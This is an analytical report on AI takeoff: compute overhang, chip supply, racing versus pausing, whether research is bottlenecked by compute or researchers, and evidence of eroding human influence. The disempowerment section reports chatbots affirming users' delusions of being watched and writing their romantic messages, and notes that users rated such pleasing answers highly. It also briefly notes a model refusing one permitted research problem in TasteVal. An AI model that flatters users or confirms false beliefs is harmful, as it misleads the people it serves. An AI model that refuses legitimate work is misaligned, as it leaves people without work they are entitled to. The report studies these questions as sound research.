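To estimate the number of AI workers, divide the available computing capacity by the amount each worker needs. The blog post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, by a writer called devrandom, did this for the cluster of about 24,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3 70B. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With the finished model, one H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second. If each copy of the model needs 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run

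24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies.

Devrandom concluded that a company training a human-level AI by similar methods could run about a million copies on the same chips as soon as training finished. A commenter added that the ratio of training compute to running compute would stay the same for a model ten times as large if the training data did not change, since both training and running it would take ten times as much compute. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the ratio would probably rise. On this argument, a company could have an overhang without taking anyone else's chips.

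The weak point is the assumption that a human-level AI worker would need about as much compute as a copy of Llama 3, which could not do a researcher's job. A more capable system might be larger, process more text before acting, or spend much longer on each decision.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much input length alone can matter. It models Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, running on the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. To generate text, they have to read about 500 gigabytes of model data from memory repeatedly. A rack of 72 chips can share each read among many users, so adding users raises total output until the processors become the limit. With 8,000 tokens of input per user, a rack reaches that limit at about 870 users.

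Longer inputs reduce this benefit because the chips must store more data for each user and do more calculations to relate the parts of the input to one another. With 25,000 tokens of input, the processors reach their limit at about 130 users. After adjusting the model to match 111 test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

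People also use very different numbers of tokens. Meta staff averaged about a million output tokens a day, assuming about 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Devrandom's 40 tokens a second comes to about 3.5 million a day. Dividing the chips' output by these rates gives the number of workers the chips could supply.

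| Tokens generated per worker | 128,000-token inputs | 25,000-token inputs | 8,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a day | 43 million | 520 million | 1.7 billion |
| 40 a second, day and night | 12.5 million | 150 million | 500 million |
| 25 million a day | 1.7 million | 21 million | 69 million |

The highest number in the table is a thousand times the lowest, although every cell assumes the same chips and model. Input length accounts for a factor of 40 and daily use for a factor of 25. OpenAI's whole fleet had about a fifth of these chips' computing power, so it could have supplied about 350,000 to 350 million workers if its chips were equally well suited to the task.

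Even this range does not cover all the uncertainty. People at Meta and Apple do much of their work themselves, so their token use doesn't show how many tokens it would take to replace them. The most compute-intensive case in the table comes to about 5 H100-equivalents per worker, but a system that checked its work repeatedly, or made many attempts and kept the best one, could easily need more.

The number of copies a developer can run also depends on the date. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could run about nine times as many equally capable copies on the same chips a year later. OpenAI could have achieved about the same increase by taking over every other AI chip in the world. The first system able to do a researcher's job might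 therefore start with few copies and have many within a year, even with little new hardware.

The number of AI workers is also a poor guide to what they could achieve together. Commenters on devrandom's post pointed out that identical copies might share blind spots, and that the world already has eight billion human minds. Devrandom replied that developers could give every copy a new skill at once, and that the copies could concentrate on AI research while most people are busy keeping civilisation running. How much this would speed up progress depends partly on how much the hardware available for experiments limits research.

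### What limits the supply of new chips

Once developers are making the best use of existing chips, further growth depends on several industries expanding together. In 2025 the main limits on AI chip output were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits next to the processor, and packaging joins the two into one unit. The processors themselves were easier to make, but they are of little use to an AI company without memory. A better processor design would not have removed these limits, and new chip and memory factories take years to build.

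Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. An AI data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips are rated for, because servers, networks and cooling use power too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, Colossus, needed 300 megawatts. By early 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, enough for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, and had cost about $35 billion.

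Plans for new data centres have grown faster than construction in some places. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that developers added 25 gigawatts of projects to the American pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the previous quarter. In North America's main data centre markets, capacity under construction fell slightly during 2025, from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts. These construction figures may miss large AI sites elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of a general slowdown. Permits, grid connections and local votes against data centres can delay projects that already have funding.

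Money may become the tightest constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending by the large cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

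Better chips alone would not sustain fourfold annual growth in computing power. The performance buyers got per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If this continued, quadrupling the total computing power of new chips every year would still require spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of the world economy. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. This is the sales-driven feedback loop that 80,000 Hours describes, and it would have to be far stronger than it was in 2026.

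AI developers can take hardware from other users, which lets their own stock grow faster than the total supply for a while. Once little is left to take, their growth has to slow to the industry's rate unless they can get the industry to grow faster. Flat spending would make a long run of large hardware increases much less likely. AI would still progress, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still find better methods.

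Demand may absorb the new supply as it arrives. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and token use about tenfold. At those rates, demand would use up even a fivefold surplus of capacity in about 18 months. The comparison is rough because many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, but it suggests that a developer with a breakthrough would have to take most of its extra chips from paying customers, unless it had kept some in reserve or had just finished a large training run.

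### Would racing or pausing make the overhang smaller?

Some people have used the danger of an overhang to argue for faster AI development. If the most capable AI always needed most of the world's AI hardware, a breakthrough could not release thousands of equally capable systems overnight, because there would be no spare hardware to run them on. Capabilities would rise in smaller steps, and people would have time to adapt to each one. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, attributes this argument to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who made it in 2023.

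Yudkowsky and Soares reject it, partly because AI abilities may have thresholds. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to invent better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. They argue there is plenty of room for such gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb. Like devrandom, they also argue that if building a powerful AI takes far more hardware than running it, the end of training frees enough chips for many copies, however fast the developer raced to build it.

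Their other objection is that a series of small steps doesn't by itself teach people how to make AI safe. Developers train AI systems without being able to specify what goals those systems will end up with. Some of the research needed to change that must be done in sequence, so more frequent new models may not speed it up. This objection would hold even if racing did prevent an overhang. A supporter of racing could reply that some safety problems appear only in capable systems, so earlier and smaller steps would give researchers more to study.

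Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Altman later pursued a huge expansion of computing hardware. That casts doubt on how seriously he took the argument, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The history of the chip market is better evidence. Racing can shrink the overhang only if it uses up spare hardware faster than it causes companies to make more. ChatGPT set off an investment boom in which Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI still used no more than about 15% of the hardware in operation. Up to then, racing had helped create a large stock of chips that the leading developer did not control. The argument could become stronger if the top companies' share keeps rising, although the total stock would keep growing too.

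The same concern is an argument against pausing AI development. If governments stopped companies from training more capable models but let them keep buying chips, hardware would build up until the pause ended. Suppose a two-year pause began at the end of 2025 and annual chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold. Buyers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 83 million in the second, taking the total from 20 million to nearly 140 million. A developer whose share of the chips stayed the same would end the pause with about seven times as much hardware, roughly the increase OpenAI could have gained at the end of 2025 by taking over everyone else's. It could then train a much larger model or run many more copies of a new one. Tallinn, Shulman and Sandberg saw this danger in a long delay to AI software.

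The calculation probably overstates the build-up, because companies buy chips partly in the hope of selling access to better models. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand surged for models that could write code and work as agents. If models stopped improving, customers would still use the existing ones, but investors would have less reason to pay for chips at the same rate. A pause would also give alignment researchers two more years, and some people would accept a larger overhang in exchange. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the researchers could learn without more capable systems.

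Governments could avoid most of the build-up by limiting new chips and data centres as well as training. The stock of hardware would then stop growing, but researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. Their progress would probably be slower than before, because much of the past fall in running costs came from training smaller models to match older, larger ones, which the pause would also restrict.

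## Tests of whether AI research is limited by hardware or by researchers

AI companies improve their software by thinking of ideas and running experiments to find out which ones work. An AI system that could do a researcher's job would let them do far more of the thinking almost at once, but the experiments would still need chips, which the basic growth equation leaves out. If AI researchers could get by with fewer experiments, or choose much better ones, software could improve very fast on existing hardware. Otherwise, progress would have to wait for new chips.

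### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a company spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute, and the price of compute halves. If σ is 2, compute per researcher quadruples, and compute takes two-thirds of the budget. If σ is ½, compute per researcher rises by 41%, and compute's share of the budget falls below half.

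The same number determines what extra researchers can achieve when the chips stay fixed. Most of the debate uses this formula:

pace of research = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Holding K at 1 and raising L gives the following speeds.

| σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
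|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and adding researchers cannot push the pace of research above a ceiling. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and labour can replace most of the compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this kind of formula with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the illustrative values used earlier for the software loop (λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5), the exponent in the growth equation is 1.3 if σ is above 1, which is enough for an explosion. If σ is 1, with compute and labour equally important, the exponent is 0.9 and percentage growth slows. If σ is below 1, the exponent falls towards 0.5, the value for a fixed human staff. An explosion on existing chips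 would then be possible only if people could have started one without AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of renting chips.

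Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion. In the baseline model, this gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, so researchers and compute are strong substitutes and an intelligence explosion on existing chips looks possible.

Whitfill and Wu's other model accounts for experiments that have to grow along with AI models. A method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so a company may need to test its ideas at close to full size. This version therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could run. Training runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically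 indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers come from the same 27 observations, and the data cannot show which model is right. The research compute figures are the weakest because AI companies rarely disclose them. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the decade, but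 nobody has shown that it did.

The baseline estimate also depends on the method for calculating compute prices. It stays between about 1.5 and 2.6 when Whitfill and Wu drop the early years, leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But with a different method for compute prices, it drops to 0.89, and the inputs become complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, although it falls below 1, the boundary that matters for an explosion. Its margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

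Whitfill and Wu later wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other researchers. The paper calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive and proposes an experiment in which an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so the paper also suggests varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

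### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Davidson addressed the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that if the same value applied to AI research, an explosion on existing chips would end before software became ten times as efficient. In the formula above, this value limits research to about five times its starting pace. According to Davidson, economists' other estimates imply limits of between 2 and 100 times.

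Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers of the same kind, whereas AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

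Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, end failing ones early, or work on improvements that need little testing, and a shortage of compute would block progress only if it blocked all of these routes.

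Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that more efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. Over the decade before Davidson wrote, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near the size of the largest ones. Software progress did not slow down, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size matter.

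This is good evidence against a σ near zero, the value in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Taken literally, that value would also mean AI companies gained almost nothing from doubling or tripling their staff each year. The evidence doesn't rule out a value such as 0.7, because a growing staff could then have partly made up for the missing experiments. Total compute for experiments also rose throughout, so the record doesn't show what would happen if it stopped rising.

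Davidson considers a speed limit below ten times the present pace implausible and one below thirty times doubtful. He bases these judgements on thinking through what researchers could do with abundant labour and on talking to some of them, so they carry less weight than the evidence on experiments. He prefers a σ between 0.83 and 1, and expects the exact value in that range to matter little while AI labour is up to a thousand times the human contribution. Yet at a thousand times, the formula gives about 10 times the present pace if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1, which is a large gap for a process in which progress speeds up further progress. Overall, he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

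### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Two people with the same chips can learn very different amounts, depending on which experiments they run. Researchers call the skill of choosing experiments well "research taste", which also includes finding problems worth solving, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the last two of these on eight AI research problems. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, with at least two on each problem, and gave the same problems to 20 AI models. Both the experts and the models described their experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported back, so the participants' own coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use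 up to 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar one that they did not use. The task is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of messy web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection becomes good at all nine. The collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A researcher has to judge which pages to discard and how often to repeat the Zulu ones, and every wrong guess uses up chip time.

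The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best human attempt on each problem. If that attempt used 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would typically have needed about 17. An attempt cost an average of $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

Better taste eases the bottleneck because it has the same effect as more experimental hardware. In the formula, extra copies of an AI researcher raise L, while better taste raises K. At σ = ½, unlimited labour can at most double the pace, but if better taste makes each hour of chip time yield 2.3 times as much, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.6 times the original pace. The ceiling would keep rising as long as taste kept improving, even with no additional chips.

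Models' efficiency with chip time doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, so newer models reach a good result much sooner. Another year at the faster rate would multiply efficiency by 16, while OpenAI's hardware has been growing about fourfold a year. However, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much chip time they took, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

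One of Jaffe and Sherburn's side experiments comes close to directly measuring how well AI labour can replace experiments. They made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. The model began to write down predictions and decide in advance when it would stop a failing experiment. It needed about 28% less chip time to reach the same score, though the margin of error includes no reduction, and total spending rose 53%. Thinking also runs on chips, so a company that replaces experiments with AI labour still needs hardware for that labour.

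A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best forecasts closed about half of the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about 2030.

### Why eight problems cannot settle the question

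Scores often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, so a different set of eight could have produced quite a different average. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37, and the model refused to attempt one of the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's score.

The problems also suit AI because each one has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, however, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Those experts first measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had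 classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the test is weak evidence about who would be better at inventing methods.

TasteVal's most serious gap on the hardware question is scale. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on whether researchers must test ideas at close to full size. TasteVal runs small experiments and scores them at the same small size, so it can't show whether a method that works in small experiments would still help a model thousands of times larger. It also allows only one experiment at a time. A large cluster can run many at once, but researchers still have to wait for one round of results before they can use it to plan the next.

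Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless calculated what their trend would imply if it held at the largest companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* provides the threshold for self-sustaining progress, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability. It estimates that software must become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point, and that software efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, and that this gain is rising.

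That 9% comes from engineers' own reports and leaves out taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn add their trend, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Automating the last part of the human work could therefore matter more than automating the first.

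### Research without a clear score

AI agents have also done well on safety research when they could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. As in TasteVal, people had already chosen the problems and the scoring method.

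Models do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. Anthropic's TASTE test measures how often a model makes the same choice as experienced researchers between two proposals for AI safety experiments, across 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the recorded choices 77% of the time. The best model in the August 2026 paper, by Baig, Joren and Benton, matched them 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance with only 92 pairs. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

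TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work, so a model with better judgement than theirs could get a low score. But newer models improved quickly on TasteVal and not on TASTE, and a simple explanation is that training works best where a computer can check the answer. If so, a company could have millions of capable AI researchers and still depend on a few experienced people to choose which problems the AIs work on.

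### How much AI speeds up developers

AI took over coding before other parts of AI research, so its effect on programmers is an early sign of how much cheap AI labour helps. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The trial became well known because most people had expected the opposite.

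That result is now out of date because AI tools have improved. METR (2026) began repeating the trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks in case METR assigned them to the group without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

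The newest controlled study avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task is real AI research that saves compute, but it is only one task with a clear score. The study also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds up research compared with using none.

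Surveys suggest gains of a similar size. In May 2026 METR reported a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR also gave reasons to doubt that the increase was that large. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity in the research on AI coding assistants, though individual studies typically used only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

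Faster coding does not necessarily speed up progress. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI assistants and agents at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent more of the code back for changes. The study was not randomised, and most of these firms do not develop AI, but an AI company whose staff must check everything its agents write could have the same problem. The formula for compute and labour omits this limit because it treats AI and human researchers as interchangeable.

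The most capable models still fall short of replacing researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

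AI companies have much better evidence about their own bottlenecks. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently considered AI labour a good use of scarce chips, though the share may have started out tiny. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to internal information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR reports that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

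## Signs of lost or kept human influence in present institutions

The gradual account does not require AI that can replace a researcher, so if it is correct, the early stages of erosion could already be under way wherever people use AI to work, get advice or make decisions. But much of what looks like lost influence may only be people using a good tool.

### What would count as lost influence

Alex Bick of the St Louis Fed and his co-authors estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work by November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. These estimates measure how many people use AI, not who is in charge. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have more control over the result than before, because she can try five designs in a day and choose one.

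People's ability to contest a decision and get it reversed would be a better indicator of human influence than how much an institution uses AI. Suppose two benefits offices each use AI to decide 10,000 claims a month, and each refuses 1,000 and receives 200 appeals. In one office, staff reread the appealed cases, overturn 60 refusals, and can process urgent claims by hand if the system fails. In the other, staff ask the same AI to check its own refusals, overturn none, and cannot pay anyone during an outage. Both offices would report the same use of AI, but claimants have far more influence in the first.

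The number of overturned refusals and the override rates that RAND proposes tracking can both mislead, because an office with an excellent system would have few mistakes to correct. Someone would still have to judge a sample of cases independently. An official who may overrule the system but has only two minutes for each case has little practical power to do so. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct than these measures.

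### What people hand over to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for lost influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

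Deference and loss of skill are not by themselves signs of lost human influence. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice is not disempowered in this sense, and neither is a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because researchers can seldom tell from a chat log what someone truly values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written.

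| Category | An example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

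These rates are low, but if they applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. The AI more often endorsed what users already believed than invented something false. In some conversations it supported claims that intelligence services were watching the user. In others it wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them.

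Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was under 1%. If the staff of a company or ministry used AI in the same way, a count of their AI use would therefore include mostly harmless conversations.

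Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase.

A change in who gives ratings might explain the increase. As models made fewer simple mistakes, users had fewer to complain about, so troubled conversations could have become a larger share of the sample without becoming more common overall. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer of 2025 but fell again by the end of the period.

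Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief, probably because they did not know it was false. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of pressure, which favors systems that please people whether or not those people benefit. Training may weaken the pressure. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

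Small errors could change these results a lot. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the two could still often disagree about whether a case was mild or moderate. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the recorded cases of severe reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't follow anyone over time, because they saw each conversation in isolation, and they didn't know what the same people would have heard from a friend or a fortune-teller.

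Influence over one's own life also differs from influence over institutions. Someone could see the world clearly, act on their own values, and still lose their job and any say in the local economy. Sharma and colleagues expect work to connect the two. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams adopt the AI's judgements, a growing share of economically and culturally important work could stop reflecting human values. Their data do not test this because they do not record which teams win.

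### Whether people can still do the work themselves

Delegation is hard to reverse if people can no longer do the work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested the earliest stage of this process. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 308 people to practise fraction problems with an AI assistant and 277 to practise without one, then took the assistant away.

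People who practised with AI did better during practice, but they solved 71% of the last three test problems, compared with 77% for people who practised alone. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. Before comparing the groups, the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or could not solve any of three simple problems. They excluded similar shares of both groups, 12% and 13%, so an initial difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

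Participants took the test right after the practice, so they may have lost patience rather than skill, and the gap might disappear within a day. Still, an institution that judged its staff by their work with AI would have overestimated what they could do without it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When later working on their own, people who had asked for AI help got 3.42 items a minute right, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. But the researchers randomised only the cost of AI help and let participants choose whether to use it, so the gap may exist because weaker players asked more often.

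Better evidence of lasting loss would have to come from real work over months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall is worrying, but other things may have changed at those centres over the same period. The paper also mentions a randomised study in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library, and another study that detected no loss of skill after AI help. It concludes that such experiments do not by themselves establish lasting loss.

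A hospital could guard against the danger by having doctors do some examinations without AI. But those doctors might miss growths that the AI would have found, so hospitals that compete on results or fear lawsuits might be reluctant to do it.

### Workers' share of American income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

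Comparing 49.6% with the long-run 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use would exaggerate the fall, because definitions of the labour share differ. The most widely quoted measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

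The labour share began to fall long before AI could do much paid work. According to Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026), it averaged 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% between the start of 2020 and mid-2026. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post, compared the latest fall with earlier ones. Richard Audoly, one of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists who wrote the post, told Scheid that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the fall should be steepest in the industries where AI is most useful.

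Workers' share of income can fall even as their pay rises. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 0.7% more than consumer prices while output per hour rose 2.4%, so workers gained a little but less than owners did.

Economists disagree about why labour's share of income has fallen over the longer term. Brent Neiman thinks technology is probably the most important cause, with AI as the latest example. He and his colleagues found that the share had also fallen in Germany, Japan, China and India, and that it had generally fallen most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest. Other economists blame the market power of large companies. Housing costs, tax rules that encourage business owners to take their pay as profit, and changes in how statisticians count software and research spending may also have lowered the measured share. Neiman replies that these explanations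 do not account for the decline in other countries or inside the largest American companies.

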